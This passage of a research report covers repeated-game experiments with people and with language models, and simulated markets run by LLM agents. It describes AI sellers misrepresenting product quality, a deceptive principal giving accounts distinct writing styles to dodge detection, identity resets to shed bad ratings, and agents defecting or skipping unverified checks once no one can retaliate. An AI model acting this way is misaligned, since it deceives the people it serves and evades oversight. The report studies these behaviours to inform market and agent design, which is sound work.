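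The group with a 50% chance of meeting the computer cooperated most, as the committed-type model of Kreps and colleagues predicts. But the group with a 0.1% chance cooperated about as much as ordinary partners, so people evidently already believed that a partner might be cooperative, without the experimenter's prompting. Andreoni and Miller found that this belief was well founded, because some of the strangers were still cooperating after 200 rounds even though they couldn't build reputations.

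### Why cooperation unravels slowly

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey and colleagues pooled data on 340 people from five earlier studies, including Andreoni and Miller's, to find out why such experiments disagree. They also ran a new experiment with up to 30 games per person.

In every study, people gradually adopted what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates up to a chosen round, as long as the partner does too, and then defects for the rest of the game. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. In Andreoni and Miller's study, 29% of players' choices fitted a threshold strategy in the first game and 79% in the last.

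This explains the conflicting trends. The average first defection moves later as beginners stop defecting haphazardly in the early rounds, while people who already use a threshold shift that threshold earlier. The average can therefore move later for a while even as cooperation unravels from the end. In the most cooperative version of the new experiment, the round in which cooperation most often broke down became earlier by about one round for every ten games.

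Embrey and colleagues also looked at what makes people cooperate in the first place. They imagine a player who thinks the partner will either play grim trigger or always defect, and ask how likely grim trigger must be for the player to do at least as well by playing it as by always defecting. With this report's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten contracts, two grim-trigger players earn 30 each, while a player who always defects earns 14 against grim trigger. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns 1 less than always defecting. The player therefore needs to believe the partner has at least a 1 in 17 chance of playing grim trigger, or 1 in 3 with three contracts.

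The new experiment varied both the number of rounds and the temptation to defect:

| Rounds and temptation | Chance of grim trigger needed | Round-one cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-one cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, high | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| 8 rounds, high | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| 4 rounds, low | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
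| 8 rounds, low | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because people can gain more by cooperating. Embrey and colleagues compared an eight-round game with high temptation to defect and a four-round game with low temptation. In both games, people needed to be equally confident that their partner would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile, and round-one cooperation showed no statistically significant difference. A common explanation is that people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, but if that were the main reason, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

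The payoffs also affect how quickly cooperation unravels. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each participant learned from experience, then simulated many more games. In the eight-round game with low temptation, the best plan by the last game was to defect first in round five or six. Waiting longer lowered a player's payoff only slightly, so people had only a weak reason to change. After 1,000 simulated games, cooperation survived only in the early rounds and was still declining. When the same simulated people faced the high-temptation payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games.

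### A month of play

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited 113 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1. The 94 people who finished played an average of 375 games each.

For about a week, people defected earlier and earlier. From day seven on, the timing of first defections no longer changed significantly from one day to the next. Even on the last day, people cooperated at the start of each game and defected mostly near the end.

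Mao and colleagues attribute this stability to 36 players, nearly 40% of the total, who almost never defected first. From day seven on, each of them cooperated for as long as their partner did, including in round ten, in at least 80% of games. The other 58 gradually moved their first defection earlier. The steady cooperators earned significantly less than the others every day from day two on, but kept cooperating. In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had deliberately resisted defecting first, even after others had treated them selfishly.

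The steady cooperators gave selfish players a reason to keep cooperating until near the end. In the researchers' simulations, cooperation unravelled if there were too few steady cooperators. Players earned 84% of what full cooperation would have brought, according to a summary on Decision Science News.

In Embrey and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, removing the most cooperative people had only a limited effect on the speed of unravelling. Mao and colleagues have the stronger evidence on how long cooperation can last, since they watched people play for a month. But their payoffs were unusually favourable to cooperation. By Embrey and colleagues' formula, cooperating was worthwhile if a player believed there was just a 1 in 9 chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner. If defecting were more tempting, a large minority of steady cooperators might not stop the unravelling.

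### The centipede game

Economists have also tested backward induction with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting it continue. A player gets more by ending the game now than by letting the other player end it on the next turn, but would get even more by ending it on their own next turn. Backward induction implies that the first player should end the game at once, and by Aumann's theorem, players with common knowledge of rationality would do so.

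Few people end the centipede game on the first turn. In the best-known experiment, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran in 1992, fewer than 10% of participants did so even after ten games, and fewer than 2% did so in a longer version, according to Embrey and colleagues. Most learned to end the game earlier, but some never ended it at all. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that a small share of altruists could explain much of this, since selfish players then gain by waiting. Whether or not that explanation is right, the players evidently didn't have common knowledge of rationality.

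In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players have to learn to stop switching between cooperation and defection. They don't have to learn this in the centipede game, because the first defection ends the game.

### A known end compared with a random one

All of these games had a known end. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared known and random endings among 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a die decided after each round whether the game continued, with the odds set so that games also lasted one, two or four rounds on average. No two people met in more than one game.

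Once people had played a few games, the four-round versions gave these cooperation rates:

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, after four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In round four, people who knew the game was ending cooperated about as rarely as people who played a single round (10%). They also cooperated less in round one than people whose game ended at random, so they seem to have anticipated the end. With two rounds, the gap in round one was larger, with 13% cooperating when the end was known and 31% when it was random.

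Dal Bó also tested the threshold for δ derived earlier. In theory, mutual cooperation required a continuation probability of at least 0.54 with one set of payoffs and 0.45 with another. When the probability was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. People therefore responded to the threshold, although 19% is far below the full cooperation that theory allows.

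People still try to defect in the last round when a game ends at random. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer and told them it would follow grim trigger. With the payoffs in the experiment, cooperating was the better choice whenever δ was above 0.5. Since δ stayed the same throughout a game, anyone who had reason to cooperate in round one had the same reason in every later round.

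But many people cooperated at first and then defected. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", because the players seem to be betting on which round will be the last. The players may wrongly believe that the game becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. In a game between two people, a player might also defect for fear that the partner is about to, but here the partner was a computer that would never defect first.

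End-timing became more common as players gained experience. In the 2021 version of the study, in which 100 students played 24 games each, students who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to engage in it. Duffy and colleagues hadn't expected end-timing when they planned the experiment, so the finding needs a test designed for it. If it holds up, hiding an agent's shutdown date may deter less cheating than the theory suggests. An agent with real clues to the date, such as a shrinking list of orders, could guess better than these players did.

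### Losing track of who cheated

When people can't tell who cheated them, cooperation can collapse even without a last round. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which every round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. People cooperated 55% of the time if they kept the same partner and 6% if they got a random partner each round. But Camera and Casari found that anonymous players could sustain cooperation in indefinite games, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing cheats increased it significantly.

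People can become more cooperative with experience when their record carries over from one game to the next. According to Embrey and colleagues, Kenju Kamei and Louis Putterman let people choose their partners in a series of finite games. When people could see enough about each other's past conduct, they learned to build a reputation for cooperating, and cooperation rose over the series. They still defected towards the end of each game. Friedman and Resnick's model suggests that people who could drop a bad record between games would cheat more, unless others treated newcomers worse.

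### Applying the results to AI agents

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives language models the same payoffs and endings that these volunteers faced, and uses the results of Selten and Stoecker, Embrey and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues as its human benchmark. This comparison can show whether an agent responds to a known end as people do.

The human results are less useful for predicting how quickly cooperation among agents would unravel. People defect earlier in later games because they remember what happened in previous ones. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, a night's break partly undid this. Cooperation in round nine was about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before. An AI instance that starts each task with a fresh context has no earlier games to remember, so it may keep playing like a beginner. Training could have the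 opposite effect by giving an agent the equivalent of thousands of games' experience before its first task.

The share of steady cooperators doesn't carry over to AI agents either. Mao and colleagues studied 94 different people, 36 of whom were steady cooperators. A marketplace full of copies of one agent might contain only steady cooperators or none. The proportion would depend on which models and instructions operators chose, and could change overnight if many operators switched to a new model.

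The experiments also can't show whose future matters when an AI agent decides whether to cheat, because in them the same person makes the choices, carries the record and keeps the money. With an AI agent, the instance may make the choices while the account carries the record and the operator keeps the money.

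## Repeated games played by language models

Researchers can run much the same experiments on a language model as on the Bielefeld students, for a few cents a game. A program prompts the model for its next choice, giving it the rules, the payoffs and a record of the earlier rounds. The record is the model's only source of information about those rounds. The students played for pfennigs, but the model's points can't buy anything, so the payoffs influence its choices only if its training or the prompt leads it to treat points as valuable.

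### What models did in a known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models that seven developers released between 2024 and early 2026. Ten of the 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, measured cooperation. The prompt gave the length of the game, ten rounds, and the number of the current round. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the options, and the models wrote some text before choosing.

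| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso describes three personalities among the models. "Terminal cooperators" such as Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperate more than half the time in round ten. "Strategic exploiters" such as Gemini 3 Pro cooperate until round nine and then defect. "Unconditional defectors" such as GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperate. Some models fall between these groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly halved its cooperation in the last round, and GPT-4.1 behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro but narrowly missed the 50% cut-off in round nine.

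These percentages come from small samples. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 of 72 in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. Gemini's drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude's cooperation rates are only approximate.

Claude Opus 4.6's 57% covers all ten cooperation games and every opponent, so it is not the chance that the model treats an honest partner fairly on the last order. For the nine most advanced models, the opponents were simple programs, some of which defected in every round. Over the whole game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. A model that reacted at those rates in every round, including the last, would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated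 in the round before. The rate against a partner who had been honest throughout could therefore be much higher than 57%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of zero is easier to interpret, because the model defected in the last round against every opponent.

Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which an ordinary player builds a reputation for fairness and eventually exploits it. The Gemini 3 models' text fits this reading, since it mentions trust and reputation up to round nine and turns to defection in round ten. But a simpler explanation also works, in which a model only has to identify the last round and predict retaliation for defecting earlier. Against a partner who cooperates until cheated, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting only in round ten earns 32 points, while cooperating throughout or defecting from round nine on earns 30.

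Claude Opus 4.6's near tit-for-tat behaviour could also affect how other agents play. In Kreps and colleagues' model, even a small chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player keeps a payoff maximiser cooperating for longer. A model that reciprocates 93% of the time only approximates such a player, but the comparison suggests that a few cooperative models could prolong cooperation across a whole market.

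These percentages may not hold for later models. Cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. Neither company's models showed a steady trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, and this pattern gives no basis for predicting how they will treat a last round. An operator who upgrades the model behind a seller account may change how the account handles its last order, even if the instructions stay the same.

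### A test in which almost every model cooperated

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, got a very different result. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play the standard prisoner's dilemma against each other and copies of themselves. They told the models in one version that the interaction "lasts 10 rounds" and in the other that it "lasts at least 10 rounds".

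All five models cooperated in every round when the game lasted at least ten rounds. Four still did when it lasted exactly ten, but GPT-5 defected in the last round of every such game and never earlier.

Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models applies backward induction. This fits the four that cooperated to the end, since defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. It is less clear for GPT-5. Four of its five opponents were going to cooperate in round ten, so waiting until then to defect was its best plan, as the calculation above shows. Under full backward induction it would have defected from round one, but only if it assumed that its partners reasoned the same way, and they didn't. GPT-5's behaviour was therefore close to ideal for maximising its payoff against these opponents, though against another copy of itself it could have gained by defecting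 in round nine.

In a third study, models responded somewhat to the horizon but not to the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game. Each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. A lone free-rider gets 44, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20.

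The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it lasted exactly ten rounds. The open-ended game would last only five rounds on average, so the model wasn't just responding to a longer game. The difference fits the theory, which allows cooperation in the open-ended game but not in one with a known end. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of continuing is at least (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5.

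However, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly over the ten rounds, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the same game. Even when told that it was the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount, except at one randomness setting. Teo treats that exception as noise, and infers that the model recalls a level of cooperation suited to the type of game rather than working out what its position in the game implies.

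The sample prompt for that last test may have confused the models. It describes a ten-round task and lists only two past rounds, but then announces the final round. If the models saw the same mismatch, they had reason to doubt the announcement.

### Why the results disagree

Teo attributes the difference from Affonso's results to model size, since the models that defected at the end were probably larger than 32 billion parameters. Size may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating, or why most of the large models in Pal and colleagues' games did.

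Two of the studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and their results show how much its behaviour depends on the set-up. It cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. In Affonso's games it cooperated 20% of the time, and more often after an opponent had defected (22%) than after one had cooperated (14%).

Several things differed between the two experiments:

- **Room to reason.** Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter and forbade any explanation, though they set GPT-5 to reason at length before answering. Affonso's models wrote text first. This may be why GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, almost always defected in round ten. But Claude Opus 4.6 had the same opportunity and kept cooperating.
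- **The opponent.** A model in Pal and colleagues' games met only partners that cooperated until at least round ten. Affonso's models often met programs that had already cheated them.
- **The game.** Affonso pooled the prisoner's dilemma with other games, some of which reward different behaviour. One is about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, where staying at home isn't clearly more cooperative than going.
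- **Randomness.** Affonso used a setting that lets a model's answers vary from one run to the next, while Pal and colleagues chose settings that keep them nearly constant.

The stated goal may matter more than any of these. In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues described an open-ended game with and without a sentence telling the model to "maximize your own number of points". Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in the first round in all 50 trials without the sentence and in none with it. GPT-4o showed the same change, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 41 trials to none. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated in all 50 with the sentence included.

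Defecting from the start isn't an obvious way to maximise points in an open-ended game, because a partner may stop cooperating in response. Three of the models seem to have connected "maximise" with defection without working this out. Of the five models, GPT-5 came closest to the player that the theory assumes. It kept cooperating when that could earn it points later and, in the ten-round games, defected when cooperating couldn't.

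An operator's instructions could have a similar effect. An instruction to "keep computing costs as low as possible" gives the translation agent a reason to skip the check, even though it doesn't mention cheating. A model that cooperated in the last round under a neutral prompt may not cooperate when given this instruction.

### Changing the chance of another round

Pal and colleagues varied the continuation probability δ by telling the five models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round, which makes δ 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. They then asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round.

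Gemini 2.5 Pro played more cautiously as the horizon got shorter, cooperating in the first round in 49, 45, 30 and then 10 of 50 trials. GPT-5 kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, but at the shortest horizon it was much less likely to return to cooperation after cheating a partner. Claude Sonnet 4's choices didn't change with the horizon.

None of these values is below the threshold of 0.5, so a model that still cooperates at the shortest horizon isn't necessarily making a mistake. A δ below the threshold, such as 0.3, would have been a better test.

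Claude Sonnet 4's strategy has a different problem. It defects for one round after its partner defects, then cooperates again. A partner who always defects would alternate between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3 per round, the same as a partner who always cooperates. If the game might end at any time, always defecting is better because the 5 comes first. At a δ of 0.5, a partner who always defects can expect 7.3 points in total, compared with 6 for one who always cooperates.

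Earlier models reacted differently. According to Pal and colleagues' review, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a termination probability, even a very small one. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, kept cooperating. The review also covers *Strategic intelligence in large language models* (2025), in which Payne and Alloui-Cros entered older models in tournaments against ten standard strategies and varied the termination probability. The Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, Claude was forgiving, and OpenAI's models were relatively cooperative. Gemini gave more weight to its own payoff in those tournaments, which is consistent with its caution in the newer experiment.

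### Final-round instructions with the past held fixed

In an ordinary repeated game, a model's earlier choices affect how its partner behaves, so by the last round it is hard to separate the effect of the ending from the effect of the past. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving models the same invented records of past play and changing the prompt's description of the future. The prompt stated either that the interaction would end after the current round or that there was a 99% chance of another round.

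The study used seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each family, it tested a version with only its initial training on text, one then trained on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards.

In a prisoner's dilemma where players could pay to help others, the models helped 61% of the time in the final round and 64% when the game was likely to continue. This gap varied so much between model families that the average may mean little. Contributions to a public good were about 74% in the final round and 73% when more rounds were likely. Two of the seven games showed a clear difference. In one, about sharing a limited resource, restraint rose from 44% in the final round to 59% when more rounds were likely. This effect grew with training, from 6 percentage points in the first version to 14 in the second and 25 in the third. The other was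 the traveler's dilemma, in which players each claim an amount, and the lower claimant gets a bonus while the higher one pays a penalty. The average claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 53 in the final round to 41 when more rounds were likely.

Even these differences may not come from the horizon alone. The continuing prompt also stated that the models' actions would remain visible in later rounds and that their goal was to earn points over the long run, and either statement could have changed their choices.

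Past conduct affected the models even in the final round, when there was no later play to influence. Seeing the record of earlier rounds lowered final-round contributions to a public good by 16 points in the second version and 12 in the third, though the families again varied widely. A payoff maximiser would ignore that record, because keeping its contribution earns more in the final round whatever happened before. The models seem to have reacted to how others had treated them. People do this too, but for an AI agent it means a last-round score can depend heavily on which history the experimenter provides.

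Seeing more history can also reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues had copies of each model play each other for 200 rounds and showed them either the last two rounds or the last forty. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the first version, 8 in the second and 11 in the third. They suggest that when one player cooperates less, its partner sees this and may do the same, and these declines can reinforce each other if neither player readily resumes cooperating. Based on these results, a fresh instance with few notes could be easier to cooperate with than one that remembers every dispute, though it would also be easier for a repeat cheat to exploit.

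### Reputation among strangers

In all these experiments, a player could respond to how its partner had played. Zhu and colleagues' helping game, described earlier, prevents this because no pair meets twice. They tested the game on language model agents, which they gave the goal of maximising their own long-term payoff and had reflect on their experience between decisions. In some versions, the recipient of help could post a public message about the helper, which Zhu and colleagues call gossip.

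In the version with no last round, gossip had a large effect:

| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

When the number of rounds was known, almost no models helped without gossip. With gossip, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models still mostly refused, while some chat models helped a great deal. The reasoning models thus roughly followed the theory, responding to reputation when it could bring them future help and giving it little weight when it was about to lose its value. Cooperation also generally rose with the discount factor, especially in the reasoning models.

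This is closer to complete unravelling than anything in Affonso's or Pal and colleagues' games, where the models that defected at the end mostly waited for the last round. The agents here were prompted to pursue their own interest, which probably explains part of the difference. Without a regular partner, they also had no immediate reason to cooperate. This experiment is more relevant than those games to a marketplace seller whose customers never return, provided its operator has given it a similar goal.

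The written messages conveyed more than who had helped. Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a signal of 0 or 1, unless the agents had been given a shared meaning for the two numbers. Even with a shared meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages. A written review can explain why an agent's conduct was bad and warn that others will refuse to deal with it, which agents would have to guess from a score alone.

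Gossip also worked despite some dishonesty. In one test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. Most models compared the messages with their own experience and did better than the two liars. But every agent kept its name throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent with bad reviews can return under a new name.

### Why a hidden ending cannot test backward induction

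If a researcher runs a game for 20 rounds without telling the model how long it will last, the model's cooperation in round 20 doesn't show whether it can reason backward. The model didn't know that round 20 was the last, so cooperating could have been its best choice.

The game length that matters is the one the model expects, regardless of how many rounds the experimenter actually runs. Liu and colleagues' long games stopped after 200 rounds, but the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round each time and didn't mention the stopping point. Liu and colleagues therefore used separate prompts to study final-round decisions. Zhu and colleagues' "infinite" game ended after each agent had made only four decisions about helping. Its early end doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the agents expected the game to continue.

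A prompt that includes "this is the final round" can show whether a model defects when told the game is ending, but not whether it would have identified the last round by itself. If the prompt instead gives the game's length as ten rounds and labels the current round "10", the model must also combine the two facts. Neither prompt tests whether the model reasons backward from the last round to round nine or eight. Testing that requires a partner who is also likely to defect in the last round, because defecting earlier would be a mistake against a partner who cooperates until cheated.

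Pal and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest of these tests, though it is small. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation in both versions, GPT-5 cooperated in round ten when more rounds might follow and defected when none could. Affonso included no open-ended version, so when a model's cooperation declines gradually, the results can't separate the effect of the approaching end from that of worsening relations between the players.

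All the prompts stated outright when the game would end. A working agent may have to infer this from an order list or a note about tonight's shutdown. An agent that defects when told "round 10 of 10" might overlook such clues, and one that is good at finding them might start defecting before its operator thinks it knows the end is near.

### What cooperation in the last round means

A model that cooperates in a known last round may have a stable disposition to treat partners fairly, or it may have failed to work out that defecting would score higher. It may also have recognised a well-known game from its training data and given the answer it expects an examiner to like.

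Failure to reason is a plausible explanation for the small models' behavior. Teo's 32-billion-parameter model responded to the type of horizon but hardly ever to the final round, which is hard to square with careful weighing of the payoffs. This explanation is less plausible for the larger Claude models. Scores on Affonso's tests of strategic reasoning varied much less between models than cooperation did, and did not depend systematically on the developer. In the last round, the Claude models also referred to fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning. Affonso suggests that they value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices.

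If they do value it, the disposition may still not be firm. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped cooperating altogether when instructed in a single sentence to maximise its points. That was an older model in an open-ended game, so the result may not carry over to Claude Opus 4.6 in a last round. But it suggests to me that these models cooperate by default and that an operator can override this, at least when the stakes are points in a game.

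The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model recognises the game. Neutral letters hide the words "cooperate" and "defect", but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the ones Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments. A model that recognises them might defect because textbooks recommend it in the last round, or cooperate because it has learned that people admire cooperative AI. Its choice alone doesn't reveal the reason, and a buyer couldn't learn much from either choice about how the model handles a real order.

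Better experiments could separate these explanations. A researcher could show a model nine rounds of mutual cooperation and then say that it is in round 10 of 10, or in round 10 of 20. If the model makes the same choice in both cases, the ending doesn't affect it. In a separate session, the researcher could ask the model which option earns more in round 10 of 10 and whether the partner can still respond. If it answers correctly but cooperates anyway, a failure to understand the game doesn't explain its cooperation. Raising the gain from defection step by step would show whether a large enough gain makes the model defect, and adding an instruction to cut costs or earn more would show how easily an operator can change its behavior.

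To keep the model from recognizing the game, the researcher would have to replace it with an ordinary task, such as translating a contract. The task would include a slow line-by-line check that the seller has promised and that nobody will verify before the account closes. The researcher would count how often the model does the check on the last order and on an otherwise identical earlier one. If a model cooperates in the matrix game but skips the check, its score in the game was a poor guide to its work. If it does the check on both orders, whether or not it has reason to think anyone is watching, a settled disposition becomes the most likely explanation.

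## Simulated markets run by language-model agents

A simulated market comes closer to the translation agent's situation than a matrix game. Sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, buyers rate sellers after the sale, and each seller deals with many buyers. Some simulations also let a seller return under a new name, without its old ratings, which no player in the language-model games described so far could do.

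A seller in a market also has to judge for itself how much a bad rating will hurt it, whereas a matrix game specifies the payoff of each choice.

### Ratings alone, and ratings with deposits

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All twenty agents run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

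A seller can make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2. The platform sets the price at $8 for anything advertised as good and $3 for anything advertised as poor. A good product is worth $12 to a buyer and a poor one $4, but buyers discover the quality only after paying. An honest sale of a good product earns each side $4. Selling a poor product as good earns the seller $6 and leaves the buyer $4 worse off.

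In one version of the market, buyers can only give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and everyone sees each seller's totals. In the other, a seller can also back its claim with a deposit, which is $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer who receives a poor product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. A seller earns more by being honest than by backing a false claim with a deposit if buyers challenge more than a quarter of such claims. The seller loses the deposit in the same round, so the threat of a challenge should deter false claims as well in round ten as in round one.

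These are the averages over five runs of each version:

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor units sold as good | 45.8 (13%) | 14.0 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The fall in deception is large compared with the variation between runs, but the threat of losing a deposit may not explain it. The profits and gains in the second column are exactly what the two sides would have earned if no seller had forfeited a deposit. Unless the accounts leave out forfeited deposits, the sellers who still cheated either made their false claims without a deposit or met buyers who didn't challenge them.

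Deposits were optional, and a seller could still cheat without one and keep the full $6, because buyers had far more money than they could spend and bought everything on offer. GPT-4o mostly did not do this. Its instructions in this version described the penalty for false claims at length, which may have acted as a general warning against lying.

Every unit sold, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales, although the instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. Lei and colleagues show that a profit-maximising seller would spend its whole budget on poor goods advertised as good in every round, earning $54 a round instead of the $16 it could earn by making good ones. With ratings alone, sellers advertised poor goods as good for only 13% of units. The simulation therefore shows something about how GPT-4o behaves when told that ratings might matter, but not how well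 ratings deter cheating when they affect sales.

Other changes to the set-up affected deception as much as deposits did. Lei and colleagues ran further markets in which sellers could exchange messages, and planted news of higher fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. With ratings alone, sellers made between 7 and 10 false sales per run, compared with 46 in the original market, although the researchers had expected the pressure to encourage cheating. Adding deposits reduced false sales to one or none with the news of fees or the loan, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 with the news of a price war.

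### What sellers said about resetting their identity

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in every round of a ratings-only market, and kept the interviews out of the agents' memory so the questions wouldn't affect later play. In one question, they told a seller that its past fraud had earned it many bad reviews, which made it very hard to attract buyers. The seller could reset its identity to clear the reviews, or keep its name and try to recover. Sellers chose to reset 63% of the time.

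This choice was hypothetical, and every seller got the same question in every round, even if its real rating was excellent. The market also had a real reset, which sellers used about 10.6 times per run, or roughly once each over ten rounds. This count doesn't show how many of the sellers who reset had bad ratings, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 63%. Sellers could take only one action per round, so a reset apparently meant giving up a round's sales to clear a record that wasn't hurting them.

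In another question, sellers had to imagine that this was the final round and that their reputation would then be deleted, and say whether they would sell poor quality to maximise their profit. Every seller said yes every time. The wording may have encouraged this, since the "yes" option included the reason for choosing it.

The sellers' conduct was much less uniform. In the ratings-only runs shown in the table, the ten sellers together made an average of at least 13 good units in every round, including the last. Each could afford only four, so at least three or four sellers were still making good products at the end. In the last round they made no more than 13 poor units, though their budgets allowed 90. Their written reasoning turned more towards deception in rounds eight to ten, so the approaching end probably had some influence. But GPT-4o also cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues'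 ten-round games, and its answer to an interview question seems a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Buyers who ignore the ratings

In TruthMarketTwin, sellers chose whether to reset. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) made resets automatic and studied how buyers coped. In the simulation, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive principal controls none, three, six or nine of the sellers. It advertises cars worth $5,000 as being in much better condition than they are, and gives each account its own writing style so that the listings look unrelated.

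In Karten and colleagues' simulated market, a seller's rating is the share of positive votes among the last ten it received. When a deceptive account's rating falls below 0.3, the simulation replaces the account with a new one rated 0.8. The buyers run on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

When the principal controlled three of the twelve accounts, it took less than 5% of revenue. When it controlled nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers ran on. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but partly by buying less. They made about ten purchases per round with three deceptive accounts and six with nine.

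Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the deceptive accounts' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers could have avoided much of the remaining fraud by refusing to deal with anyone rated that low, but they didn't systematically act on the ratings. So the principal could keep making sales through accounts with poor ratings and didn't depend entirely on getting new ones.

Even a stricter buyer could not have distinguished a replacement account rated 0.8 from an honest newcomer with the same rating, which is the problem that Friedman and Resnick's dues address.

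Karten and colleagues also tried telling buyers to check each listing's price and description against the seller's rating. With six deceptive accounts and Gemini buyers, this cut the principal's share of revenue by roughly 30% without much reducing trade. They then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to buy more carefully, which raised the share of deceptive sellers it detected from 88% to 92%.

### Whether merchants learn from lost sales

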